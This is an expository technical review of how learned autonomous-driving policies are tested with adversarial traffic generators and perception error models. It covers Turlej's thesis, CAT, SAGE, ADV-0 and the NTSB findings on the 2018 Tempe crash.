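# Testing learned driving policies with adversarial traffic and plausible perception errors together

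## What a driving policy sees, and why two kinds of trouble are tested together

Software in an automated vehicle turns measurements of the vehicle's surroundings into steering, braking and acceleration. The driving policy is the part of that software that decides what the vehicle does. In a doctoral thesis at AGH University of Krakow, Turlej (2024) defines it as a module that maps a representation of the vehicle's environment to control values, or to a trajectory for a lower-level controller to follow. A learned driving policy is a trained neural network that does this. The vehicle that the policy controls in a test is called the ego vehicle.

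A driving policy's input is a list of nearby objects and lane markings that a perception system compiles from sensor data, and that list is sometimes wrong. A policy can fail because another driver does something dangerous, because the list contains an error, or because both happen at once. Test generators are programs that search for situations in which a policy fails, and they can target any of these causes. An adversarial agent is a road user whose movements the generator chooses to make the policy fail. A joint search chooses the adversarial agents' movements and the perception errors together. Its results matter only if the errors are plausible, meaning likely enough to occur on the road, or with the perception system in question, that failures involving them are worth worrying about.

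### From sensors to the policy's input

The usual sensors are radars, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A radar measures distance by emitting radio waves and timing their return. It measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the shift in the returning wave's frequency (the Doppler effect). A camera measures neither directly, so detection software has to estimate distance from an object's size or position in the image, and speed from how that estimate changes. But cameras can detect lane markings and road signs, which automotive radars cannot.

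Detection software turns the raw signals into candidate objects, each with a bounding box, and a tracker links the boxes over time. In the radar pipeline that Turlej describes, the tracker matches new boxes to the objects it is already tracking, corrects their estimated positions and speeds (usually with a variant of the Kalman filter), and starts or deletes tracks as objects appear or disappear. Between measurements, it predicts each object's position with a simple motion model. This smooths out noise but also carries errors from one moment into the next. Many vehicles then fuse the output of several sensor types, because their failures are largely uncorrelated (darkness, for example, impairs a camera but not a radar).

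The perception system's final output is a description of the lane markings and an object list, which gives the position, speed, size, heading and class of each road user. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) write W for the world as it is and W̃ for the world as the perception system reports it. In plainer terms, these are the true state and the perceived state. The perception error pattern is the difference between them over the length of a test scenario. A perception error model (PEM) takes the true state and returns a perceived state with errors like those of a perception system, so the simulator does not need to produce camera images or radar echoes.

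*Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Turlej, 2024), a summary of the thesis, sorts perception errors into three kinds. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object or lane marking that is absent from the perceived state. Cameras miss things at tunnel exits, where one part of the image is far brighter than the rest, and miss vehicles with unusual paintwork. A false detection, or false positive, is a perceived object or marking that does not exist. For example, a concrete barrier can reflect a radar wave on its way to a real car, creating a ghost car where there is none. Such ghosts are hard to filter out because they often move consistently from one measurement to the next.

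The remaining kind is the state-estimation error, in which the perception system detects an object but gets its position, heading, size or speed wrong. For example, the bottom of a rolling wheel is momentarily at rest relative to the road while the top moves at twice the car's speed, so a strong radar reflection from the rim can badly distort the speed estimate. The boundary between the kinds is partly a convention, because testers count a large enough position error as one missed detection and one false detection instead. They typically decide by how much the reported box overlaps the real one.

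Perception of lane markings has the same problems. A thin layer of dirt or snow can hide them, old lines can remain beside new ones at roadworks, and the estimated position or curvature of a line can be wrong even when the line is clearly visible. Piazzoni and colleagues also treat misclassification, where an object is detected but given the wrong label, as a separate category, and they stress that any of these errors can change over time.

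### Learning a policy and testing it

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains in a traffic simulator. At each step it receives an observation and outputs an action, and the simulator returns a reward, a number the developer has defined to be high for good driving. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Turlej describes, collects many stretches of simulated driving, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more probable. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities. Simulators typically give the policy an accurate description of its surroundings, so it can finish training without ever encountering a ghost car. Turlej also observes that such policies struggle with events that are rare in training, and that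 they tend to disregard other possible outcomes when one is much more plausible.

In imitation learning, the developer trains a network on recordings of human driving until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did. This needs no simulator, but ordinary recordings contain few near-crashes, and a network that drifts slightly from the human's path can soon end up in situations that no recording covers.

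That drift is also why the form of the test matters. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact notation for a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what happens next. The perception system f turns the true state s into a perceived state ŝ = f(s), the policy π chooses an action a = π(ŝ), and the simulator computes the next true state from s and a. In an open-loop test, the next state comes from a recording regardless of what the policy decides, and the tester only compares the policy's plan with what the recorded driver did. Open-loop tests are easy to run and can show that a plan is odd, but they cannot show a crash that builds up over several seconds of the policy's own decisions.

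### A braking example

Two cars are travelling in the same lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 15 m apart. The front car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, and the ego vehicle behind it brakes equally hard d seconds later. Both cars need about 52 m to stop once they brake, so the gap shrinks only by the 25d metres the ego vehicle travels during the delay. The ego vehicle stops 15 − 25d metres behind the front car, or hits it if d exceeds 0.6 s.

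Suppose d is 0.2 s with perfect perception. The ego vehicle loses 5 m and has 10 m left, so it passes a test of adversarial traffic alone.

If the front car instead keeps a constant speed but is deleted from the perceived state for half a second, the policy might accelerate because the lane looks empty. Even at 2 m/s², the gap would shrink by only 25 cm before the front car reappeared, so the policy also passes a test of perception errors alone.

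When the two are combined, the front car vanishes from the perceived state just as it starts to brake. The policy receives evidence of the braking 0.5 s late, and the usual 0.2 s delay brings d to 0.7 s. A delay that long requires a gap of 17.5 m, but the gap is only 15 m. The cars collide about 3.9 s after the front car began to brake, at a closing speed of 4.2 m/s. By then the perception system has been working correctly for more than three seconds.

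The timing matters as much as the duration. If the same half-second gap begins 0.2 s before the braking, d is 0.5 s and the ego vehicle stops with 2.5 m to spare. A tracker may not help. The tracker that Sadeghi and colleagues use assumes constant velocity and deletes an object only after one second without an observation. Here it would keep the front car on the list, but at 25 m/s while the car was slowing down. The policy would then receive a state-estimation error instead of a missed detection, with much the same delay.

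A sensible policy would not tailgate at fifteen metres while driving at 90 km/h, but another car can create that gap by cutting in. This is one reason to let a generator control the traffic as well as the perception errors.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo SUV in automated mode, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the label and the predicted path changed:

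| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
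| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the SUV's path |

The system tracked her from 5.6 s before impact until the crash, but it kept changing its classification of her. Each time the class changed, the prediction software stopped using her earlier positions, so it treated someone who had been walking across the road for seconds as a stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane. The design also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only while it continually detected and classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

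The software detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 m in a second. Even without the delay, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s², and the system was designed not to brake at that limit just to reduce the severity of an impact. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

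The NTSB named the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road, as the probable cause. It attributed the contributing factors it listed next to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Piazzoni and colleagues say a perception error was the leading cause of a fatal 2018 accident, presumably this one. That is a stronger claim than the investigators made.

Neither a jaywalker nor an unstable label was unusual. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Based on the NTSB's description of the design, an unstable label on a cyclist riding along the next lane would probably have done little harm, since the default prediction, that the cyclist would continue in the lane, would have been roughly right. The software might also have correctly predicted the path of a jaywalker with a stable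 label, but it had no good way to do so when the label kept changing.

Volvo and Uber each later simulated the crash. Volvo tested its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. It tried 20 variants of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle and assumed ideal sensors. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo varied only the traffic, its simulation doesn't show how the braking would have performed with a confused classification. Uber replayed the crash with its software of September 2018, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 s before impact and braked in time. But both the perception and the path prediction were correct in that run, so it doesn't show which improvement was enough.

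By the NTSB's account, the rule about tracking history and the braking pause were explicit design decisions, so an engineer could find them by reading the specification. A learned policy can depend on stable labels in the same way without anyone having written that dependence down.

### How both tests can pass

A perception test compares the perceived state with the true state on recorded data and scores the differences. Sadeghi and colleagues show that a sequence of perceived states can score very highly and still make the planner break a driving rule. Brief errors can have little effect on the score. If one of ten cars in view goes undetected for half a second of a one-minute drive, less than a thousandth of the expected detections are missing. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that common scores leave out when an error occurs, how long it lasts, whether it makes an obstacle look nearer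 or farther, and whether the object matters to the current manoeuvre. Scores could in principle include these factors, but it is harder to address their last objection, that the harm depends on the policy. One policy may tolerate ghost cars and react badly to wrong labels, while another does the opposite.

A traffic test with perfect perception has the complementary gap, because it measures the policy only at zero error. Adding random perception errors to ordinary traffic closes that gap very slowly. Suppose the policy's perception misses the front car for half a second at a random moment once every ten minutes. If, as in the braking example, the miss must begin within the last tenth of a second before the front car brakes to matter, then roughly one braking event in 6,000 will coincide with such a miss. Hand-written tests do not solve this either, since Turlej warns that learned policies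 can make wrong decisions in situations that look easy to a person.

Testing every combination of traffic situation and perception error is impractical. With 1,000 traffic situations and 1,000 error patterns, a tester needs 2,000 runs to try each by itself and a million to try every pair, and nearly all of those million runs will be uneventful. This is why researchers are interested in generators that search for the pairs that cause trouble.

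## Generating adversarial behaviour of other road users

The usual way to generate dangerous traffic is to describe the other vehicles' movements with a list of numbers, simulate a drive, score the result, and change the numbers to improve the score. Turlej's thesis is a useful example because he builds a generator of this kind and later extends it to perception errors. In the basic version, the policy under test always receives the true state.

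Turlej runs the learned policy inside the search because a generator that only makes traffic harder could miss the policy's failures in situations that look easy. Another option is to train an adversary against the finished policy with reinforcement learning. But once such an adversary finds one way to cause a crash, it may keep repeating it, and Turlej wants to collect varied failures.

### From a list of numbers to a moving car

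Each adversarial agent has two controls, a steering angle δ and an acceleration a. Turlej makes both piecewise linear functions of time, so the generator picks values at certain moments and joins them with straight lines. The parameter vector q contains all the chosen values. For example, two agents with six values per control would need 24 numbers. This encoding makes limits easy to enforce, because if the chosen values are within the limits, the lines between them are too.

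The agents' controls are fixed before the drive starts, so if the ego vehicle does something unexpected, an agent carries on with its planned manoeuvre, even when a human driver would brake to avoid a crash.

A kinematic bicycle model turns the controls into motion. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, then computes the car's path from geometry alone. If x and y are the position of the centre of mass, ψ the heading, v the speed and a the acceleration, the rates of change are ẋ = v cos(ψ + β), ẏ = v sin(ψ + β), ψ̇ = (v/l_r) sin β and v̇ = a. The angle β between the car's heading and the direction its centre of mass moves in depends on the steering angle δ through β = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r)), where l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles.

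The model has no tyre friction, so the limits on the controls have to keep the motion physically possible. Turlej limits acceleration to ±4 m/s², which is moderate (the braking example above used 6 m/s²). His steering limit of 0.125, presumably in radians and so about 7 degrees, allows some swerves that no ordinary car could perform. Elsewhere in the thesis he places each axle 2 m from the centre of mass, so a car at 25 m/s with full permitted steering would have a sideways acceleration of about 19.6 m/s², or twice gravity. Ordinary tyres lose their grip at roughly half that.

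### Simulating and searching

In each simulated drive, the policy receives the lane markings and the positions and speeds of the other vehicles every 0.1 s, and returns a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator moves all the vehicles forward in steps of 0.05 s. It stops at the first collision or at a time limit, set to 9 s in the experiments. The generator then computes the cost of q.

The cost can jump when q changes only slightly, because an agent that brakes a little earlier may cause the policy to swerve instead of slowing down. A policy with random outputs can also produce different costs for the same q. Gradient-based methods work poorly under these conditions, so Turlej uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the cost of each candidate.

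The swarm is a group of candidate vectors, called particles, which start at different points. Each particle has a position q and a velocity u, which in this context is the change from one round to the next and has nothing to do with a car's speed. After simulating every particle, the algorithm stores the best position p that each particle has found so far and the best position g that any particle has found. In the standard form of the algorithm, it then updates every particle:

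- u ← ωu + c₁r₁(p − q) + c₂r₂(g − q)
- q ← q + u

The term ωu keeps a particle moving in its previous direction, while the other two terms pull it towards its own best position and the swarm's best position. The constants ω, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of these effects, and r₁ and r₂ are newly drawn random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose one entry of q is an agent's acceleration two seconds into the drive. Its value is −1 m/s² and its last change was −0.5. The particle's own best value is −1.5 and the swarm's best is −3. With ω = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the next change is −0.35 − 0.3 − 1.8 = −2.45, so the agent will brake at 3.45 m/s² in the next simulation. Overshooting the swarm's best value in this way lets the swarm explore beyond what it has already found.

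Turlej does not report how many particles or rounds the search used, so it is unclear how many simulated drives each of his scenarios required.

### The cost function and its signs

The generator minimises f(q) = Σ wⱼCⱼ(q), a weighted sum of five terms, so a negative contribution acts as a reward. As printed, three of the terms reward the opposite of what Turlej says he wants.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Effect as printed | Intended effect |
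| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front collision | whether the ego vehicle's front hits an agent, and the speed difference | 15 | rewards a crash, but less if the ego vehicle is much faster | larger reward if the ego vehicle is much faster |
| Rear collision | the ego vehicle's acceleration when it is hit from behind | 1 | penalises the crash if the ego vehicle is accelerating, rewards it if braking | the same |
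| Time to collision | the shortest time to collision during the drive, capped at 10 s | −2 | rewards long times | reward short times |
| Distance | the smallest distance between the centres of the ego vehicle and any other vehicle | 0.3 | rewards closeness | the same |
| Novelty | the distance in parameter space from earlier scenarios | 1 | rewards similarity | reward difference |

When the ego vehicle is faster than the agent, the front-collision term is −[0.01(v_agent − v_ego) + 1]. The weighted cost is −13.5 if the ego vehicle hits an agent that is 10 m/s slower, but −12 if the agent is 20 m/s slower, so the worse crash gets a smaller reward. Swapping the two speeds in the formula would give −16.5 and −18, as intended. Any such crash still gets a large reward, so the error affects only the ranking of crashes by severity. If the agent is at least as fast as the ego vehicle, which can happen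 when they touch during a lane change, the reward is always 3.

The rear-collision term adds a penalty of 10 if the ego vehicle is speeding up, to discourage agents from chasing it. If the ego vehicle is braking, the cost is its acceleration times a constant, so braking at 4 m/s² with a constant of +1 gives a reward of 4. The constant is negative in the thesis text, which would turn the reward into a penalty, but the table of parameters gives +1, which matches the intention.

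The sign of the time-to-collision term matters most. Time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to collide if they all kept their current acceleration. If a car drives alongside the ego vehicle at the same speed, 3.5 m away, its time to collision is infinite, so the cap of 10 s applies and the printed weight gives a cost of −20. The distance term adds about 1, for a total of −19. A front collision at a speed difference of 10 m/s, with the two centres 4.5 m apart, has a cost of −13.5 + 0 + 1.35, or about −12. If the other two terms are ignored, minimising the printed function would therefore favour the uneventful drive over the crash. With a weight of +2, the uneventful drive would have a cost of about +21, and the cost of the crash would still be about −12.

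Turlej's search found crashes, so his program presumably used the intended sign and the mistake is only in the printed version. His scenarios also vary, but this is weaker evidence for the novelty term, because a randomised search would produce some variety on its own.

The distance term has a small weight because it is there to guide the early search. When no vehicle comes near the ego vehicle, the collision terms are zero and the time to collision stays at its cap, so without the distance term these harmless scenarios would all get the same score.

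### Twenty crashes on a motorway

Before running the search, Turlej checked that his policy could handle at least one dangerous situation. In a hand-written test at 25 m/s, another car moved into the ego vehicle's lane and braked hard. The policy braked at about 2.3 s, changed lanes a second later and avoided a crash.

Experiment 1 uses a straight three-lane road with the ego vehicle in the middle lane. Agent A starts about 30 m behind the ego vehicle in the left lane, and agent B starts about 40 m ahead in the right lane. Two passive cars stay in the middle lane at constant speed, one in front of the ego vehicle and one behind. All five vehicles start at 25 m/s. Turlej ran the search 20 times, adding each resulting scenario to the collection that the novelty term uses, and reports that the scenarios ended in collisions with the ego vehicle.

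Turlej describes three of them in detail. In the first, agent B brakes, accelerates again and suddenly cuts in. The policy steers sharply away and hits agent A, which has been speeding up in the left lane. In the second, B moves only partly into the middle lane while braking, and the policy does not react. Turlej suggests that the training simulator may have produced only quick lane changes, so the policy rarely encountered a car driving between two lanes. In the third, B moves in front of the ego vehicle and keeps braking. The policy brakes too little, starts to steer left and then returns to the centre of its lane, although Turlej says it could easily have escaped to the right.

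The printed settings also seem inconsistent with the partial cut-in. The plot of that drive covers less than two seconds, and the ego vehicle holds its speed throughout. If B started at the same speed and braked at the stated limit of 4 m/s², the gap would shrink by at most 8 m in that time, but it would have to shrink by about 35 m for a collision. Either B started much closer than 40 m or it braked much harder than the limit, so the stated limit is weak evidence that the agents in these scenarios moved plausibly.

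Turlej also sorted the scenarios by hand into seven classes, such as "B collides with the ego, A brakes". He used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to see whether the classes formed separate clusters. Only two main groups appeared, one mostly of crashes with A and the other mostly of crashes with B. Within a class, most of the variation came from the agent not involved in the crash. This shows a drawback of measuring novelty in parameter space, where a scenario can count as new because a distant car braked differently, even if the policy makes the same mistake.

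Turlej did not measure how often the policy crashed in ordinary traffic or with random manoeuvres within the same limits, and he did not run another generator from the same starting positions. The 20 scenarios show that the policy has several weaknesses, but without these baselines we can't tell whether the search finds them more efficiently than random sampling would.

### Keeping the traffic believable

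An agent with limits on its steering and acceleration can still drive as if it were trying to cause a crash. Turlej acknowledges that many of his scenarios are unlikely in real traffic and that some could be taken for deliberate attempts to cause an accident. He proposes penalising sudden manoeuvres, or training a neural network on recorded traffic to recognise plausible manoeuvres. He also suggests favouring crashes for which the ego vehicle is responsible, though responsibility is a separate question from whether the other driver's behaviour is likely.

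Several other generators use recorded traffic in this way. They rely on a learned traffic prior, a model trained on recordings to estimate how probable each possible future movement of a vehicle is. STRIVE, a generator from 2022, compresses traffic movements into a smaller set of variables, called a latent space, and searches that space for crashes. Its traffic prior turns each point in the space into vehicle paths. Because the prior learned to do this from real traffic, the search tends to stay near realistic behaviour.

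Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, avoid this slow search by choosing from a list of predictions. Their generator, also called CAT, takes a recorded scene and gives its first second to a motion-prediction model. The model proposes 32 possible paths for one opponent vehicle over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. CAT compares every path with the ego vehicle's five most recent drives through the same scene. The score of an opponent path is

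P(path) × Σⱼ P(ego drive j) × αᵏ

where the sum covers the ego drives that the path would collide with, k is the time step of the collision and α = 0.99 slightly reduces the score of later collisions, because predictions become less certain over time. CAT then replays the scene with the highest-scoring path.

For example, suppose the five ego drives are equally probable. An opponent path with a probability of 0.30 would hit one of them at step 20, and another with a probability of 0.05 would hit all five at the same step. The scores are 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.049 and 0.05 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.041, so CAT selects the more probable path even though it is less likely to cause a crash. But CAT sets no minimum probability, so if only one of the 32 paths leads to a crash, CAT will choose it however improbable it is.

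Zhang and colleagues tested the generators in the MetaDrive driving simulator on 100 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They used three kinds of ego vehicle. One replays the recorded human drive without reacting to anything, one follows a rule-based driver model, and one uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a crash.

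| Traffic | Recorded drive | Rule-based driver | Learned policy | Time to generate a scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recording | 0% | 34% | 14% | none |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 s |
| CAT | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

The first row gives a baseline without an adversary, which Turlej's experiment lacks. The learned policy crashed in 14% of scenes in that baseline and in 69% with CAT. This is a large increase, but not all of the 69% can be attributed to CAT. CAT's advantage over STRIVE is small for a set of 100 scenes. The difference in speed is much larger, which matters if a developer wants to generate new scenarios continually during training.

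CAT's paths can be unrealistic even though it uses a traffic prior. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared CAT with their own generator, SAGE, on Waymo scenes in MetaDrive. Against the recorded drive, CAT caused a crash in 95% of scenes and SAGE in 76%, but CAT's average penalty for crossing road lines was 9.1, compared with 1.1 for SAGE. Against a learned policy, the crash rates were almost the same, at 30% for CAT and 28% for SAGE.

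SAGE gets this result by changing the prediction model itself. The model produces a group of paths for each scene, and the training procedure pairs better paths with worse ones. A path that obeys the map always ranks above one that doesn't. If both obey it, they are ranked by how much they endanger the ego vehicle, minus a penalty for unrealistic motion. Training then makes the better paths more probable relative to the worse ones. Nie and colleagues train two versions of the model, one mainly for danger and one mainly for realism, and take a weighted average of their parameters, θ = (1 − λ)θ_real + λθ_adv. A tester can then make the traffic more aggressive by raising λ from 0 towards 1, without further training.

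The comparison favours SAGE somewhat, because it is trained to avoid the same map violations that the test counts. The overall distribution of speeds and accelerations was slightly further from the recorded traffic for SAGE's agents than for CAT's. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SAGE finds rare but coherent manoeuvres. That is possible, but the result also shows that "realistic" can mean obeying the road layout or resembling typical traffic, and a generator can do better on one than on the other.

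*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which keeps updating the adversary while the driving policy trains. The adversary tries to reduce J, the total reward the policy earns for safe, efficient and comfortable driving, rather than looking only for crashes. The ideal adversary would choose a path with probability proportional to P_prior(path) × exp(−J/τ). The first factor gives more weight to ordinary driving, and the second gives more weight to paths that hurt the policy. A smaller τ strengthens the second factor's effect. In practice, ADV-0 samples paths from its current model, estimates J by comparing them with the policy's recent drives, and trains the model to make the more harmful paths more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original traffic model limits how strange the paths become.

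Like CAT, ADV-0 estimates harm from past drives, although the policy might react differently to the new path. The paper tests this shortcut against 12,800 full simulations. The estimate matched the simulation on which of two paths was more harmful 80% of the time. That seems good enough for choosing training scenarios, but any failure a tester reports should come from a full simulation.

On Waymo scenes in MetaDrive, a learned policy crashed in 41% of the scenes generated by ADV-0, 37% of CAT's and 35% of SAGE's, compared with 17% in the original traffic. A simple heuristic adversary made it crash in 70%. Similarly, Nie and colleagues found that a rule-based adversary made their learned policy crash in 66% of scenes, but the adversary's penalty for physically unrealistic motion was about 114, compared with 2.5 for SAGE. A high crash rate can therefore result simply from letting the adversary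 move in ways that real cars can't.

Crash rates from different experiments are not comparable. CAT made a learned policy crash in 69% of scenes in its own paper, 30% in the SAGE paper and 37% in the ADV-0 paper. The policies and test scenes differed, so each figure applies to CAT with a particular policy and set of scenes.

Perhaps the best evidence that realistic adversaries are useful comes from training policies against them. Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained against rule-based attacks completed 62% of the route in ordinary recorded traffic, while policies trained with CAT completed 72% and crashed slightly less. They conclude that the rule-based attacks made the policies too cautious. The ADV-0 experiments include a test on recorded scenes selected because they were dangerous, such as those with a time to collision below 0.4 s. When the surrounding traffic could react,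 policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% after training with CAT and 90% after training on unmodified recordings. This suggests that the generated traffic resembles real dangerous traffic in some respects, although the test took place in a simulator.

All of these searches change only how other vehicles move. In the CAT experiments, the learned policy receives its own state, its route and 72 simulated laser readings covering a radius of 50 m, and Zhang and colleagues describe no errors in that input. SAGE and ADV-0 also search over other vehicles' paths and have no variable for a missed detection or a wrong position. These searches could reveal that a policy reacts badly to a sudden cut-in, but they cannot remove the other car from the perceived state as it begins to move across.

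## Modelling missed objects, wrong positions and misplaced lane markings

A test generator needs a perception error model to remove a car from the perceived state at a chosen moment. Developers can also use such models in training, so that a policy encounters perception errors before it drives on a road.

### Independent noise and dropouts

The simplest model treats each update of the list separately. Turlej built one as a baseline for his own models. At each update, it adds a random error from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each object's position, speed and size, deletes each object with a probability of 10%, and inserts a ghost car with a probability of 5.75%. Engineers call training with random disturbances domain randomisation, and they hope that a policy that copes with many random errors will also cope with real ones.

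This model decides whether to delete an object independently at each update. The policy gets an update every 0.1 s, so the half-second gap in the braking example requires five deletions in a row. At a deletion rate of 10%, the probability of this is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A tester could increase it to about 3% by raising the deletion rate to 50%, but then, on average, half of all objects would be missing at any moment.

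Position errors have the same problem. If the model places a car 1 m too far left and then, 0.1 s later, 1 m too far right, the errors largely cancel out, because the ego vehicle barely moves sideways in that time. Averaging ten independent errors reduces their typical size to about a third, but it doesn't reduce an error that stays the same for ten updates, as a tracker's errors often do.

### Errors that last

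Turlej's own model for objects passes the true list through four steps, which handle visibility, missed detections, false detections and state-estimation errors.

The visibility step removes every object that is out of sensor range or too heavily obscured by another one. It uses a top-down view, in which each vehicle is a rectangle, to determine what is hidden.

The model then produces missed detections in two ways. When an object first comes into view, the model withholds it for a random delay, because trackers often wait for several measurements before they add an object to the list. The delay in seconds is

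T = max(0.3, |N(0, 0.55²)|)

where N(0, 0.55²) is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.55. Once the object is on the list, it has a probability of 0.001 per update of dropping out again, for a time T = max(1.47, |N(0, 1.5²)|).

The thesis calls 0.3 s and 1.47 s the mean durations, but in these formulas they are minimums. The formulas as printed give an average delay of 0.5 s and an average dropout of 1.7 s, with about two thirds of dropouts lasting exactly 1.47 s. A visible car drops out about once every 100 seconds and is missing less than 2% of the time, compared with 10% in the simple model. But each dropout lasts at least about three times as long as the gap that caused the crash in the braking example.

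In the summary of his thesis, Turlej writes that the probability and duration of a dropout depend on distance, occlusion and the time since detection, but the thesis formulas don't include this. In the formulas, distance and occlusion affect only the visibility step, and time matters only through the initial delay. To make a distant or half-hidden car drop out more often than a nearby one, a tester has to replace the constant 0.001 with a function of distance and occlusion.

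Ghost cars appear with a probability of 0.0175 per update, or about one every six seconds. Each lasts max(0.5, |N(0, 2.8²)|) seconds, which averages 2.3 s, so the perceived state contains at least one ghost about a third of the time. They are the size of a car and start around 45 m ahead, roughly in the ego vehicle's lane. Their initial speed is on average the same as the ego vehicle's, with a standard deviation of 11.7 m/s. Each ghost then moves in the direction it is facing with constant acceleration, much as a tracker would predict for a real car. Unlike a radar reflection, it has no connection to any real car or barrier in the scene.

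### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process

For wrong positions, speeds and sizes, the model uses an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random movement with a constant pull back towards a central value. If e is the current error, the update is

e ← e − λe·dt + W·dt

where dt is the time between updates, λ sets the strength of the pull and W is a new random number with mean 0.

Suppose the perceived speed of the front car is 3 m/s too high. With Turlej's value of λ = 0.5 for speed, dt = 0.1 s and a random draw of W = 1, the pull reduces the error by 0.15 m/s and the random term adds 0.1 m/s. The new error is 2.95 m/s, so the policy receives almost the same wrong speed. Without further random terms, the error would take about 1.4 s to halve. For the distance to the front car, λ is 0.11, so halving would take about 6 s.

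The thesis prints the rule differently. Its formula omits the previous value, giving only the change per step, and pulls the estimate towards the true value instead of pulling the error towards zero. Pulling the estimate and pulling the error are equivalent only while the true value stays constant. If the front car came 10 m closer over two seconds, an estimate that followed the printed rule (with the previous value restored) would move only about 1 m. Turlej's program presumably avoids this lag, and anyone who reuses the model should apply the rule to the error.

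Under that reading, the lasting errors are smaller than those in the simple model. Once the initial error has faded, typical errors are 0.8 to 0.9 m in distance and 0.5 to 0.8 m/s in speed, depending on whether the printed constants are variances or standard deviations. In the simple model, these errors are 1.1 to 1.2 m and 1.4 to 2.0 m/s. The constants for heading and acceleration are zero, so the policy presumably receives those values without errors.

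All these constants are illustrative. Turlej leaves calibration against real sensor data to future work, so the rate of one dropout every 100 seconds isn't an estimate for any actual radar.

### Lane markings

A lane marking is a curve, and the model describes it with five numbers. Four are the coefficients of a cubic polynomial

d(s) = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + c₃s³

where d is the marking's sideways distance from the ego vehicle at a distance s ahead. The coefficient c₀ gives the sideways offset at the vehicle, c₁ the direction of the marking, c₂ its curvature and c₃ how the curvature changes. The fifth number, h, is the length over which the perception system can see the marking.

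An error in c₀ shifts the whole marking sideways by the same amount, while an error in any other coefficient shifts it more at greater distances. For a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, c₂ is about 0.0005. If the perceived value is 0.0006, the marking is out of place by 25 cm at 50 m and 81 cm at 90 m.

Other vehicles also affect the perceived geometry. The model places sample points along each true marking and removes those that a vehicle hides. If several consecutive points are hidden, it also discards all points beyond them. It then fits a new cubic to the remaining points. If a lorry hides the place where the road starts to bend, the fitted marking may continue straight. This links traffic and lane perception, because an adversarial agent that cuts in can also hide the road ahead.

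The perceived length h fluctuates around a value 5 m shorter than the visible length. When a vehicle suddenly hides 15 m or more of the marking, the model immediately draws a new length instead of gradually shrinking the old one.

The chance of missing a marking altogether depends on h. For the two markings of the ego vehicle's own lane, the probability per update is

P = 0.001 + 0.01 × (90 − h)/90

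with h in metres. A marking visible for the full 90 m disappears about once every 100 seconds. If traffic shortens it to 30 m, P rises to 0.0077 and the marking disappears about every 13 seconds. Markings further to the side have a higher base probability. The chance that a missing marking returns rises with the time it has been gone, and about half return within 1.6 s, assuming the formula measures time in seconds. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 40 m in that time.

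Each coefficient also has its own Ornstein–Uhlenbeck error, but these errors decay quickly. For the offset c₀, λ is 5.5, so an error shrinks by more than half in a single update and by about 98% in half a second. After that, the offset is typically wrong by only 2 to 4 cm. The model therefore can't reproduce the roadworks case, where a perception system might follow an old line for hundreds of metres. It also doesn't generate false lane markings.

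Published measurements suggest that real offset errors can be much larger. *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (2020) reports camera tests on race tracks 9 to 12 m wide. The average error in the vehicle's sideways position was 5% to 10% of the track width, or about 0.5 to 1.2 m, and the average heading error was about 3°. These averages cover only the frames in which the system produced an estimate. The position errors are more than ten times the typical offset error in Turlej's model, although they don't transfer directly to motorways because a race track is much wider than a motorway lane.

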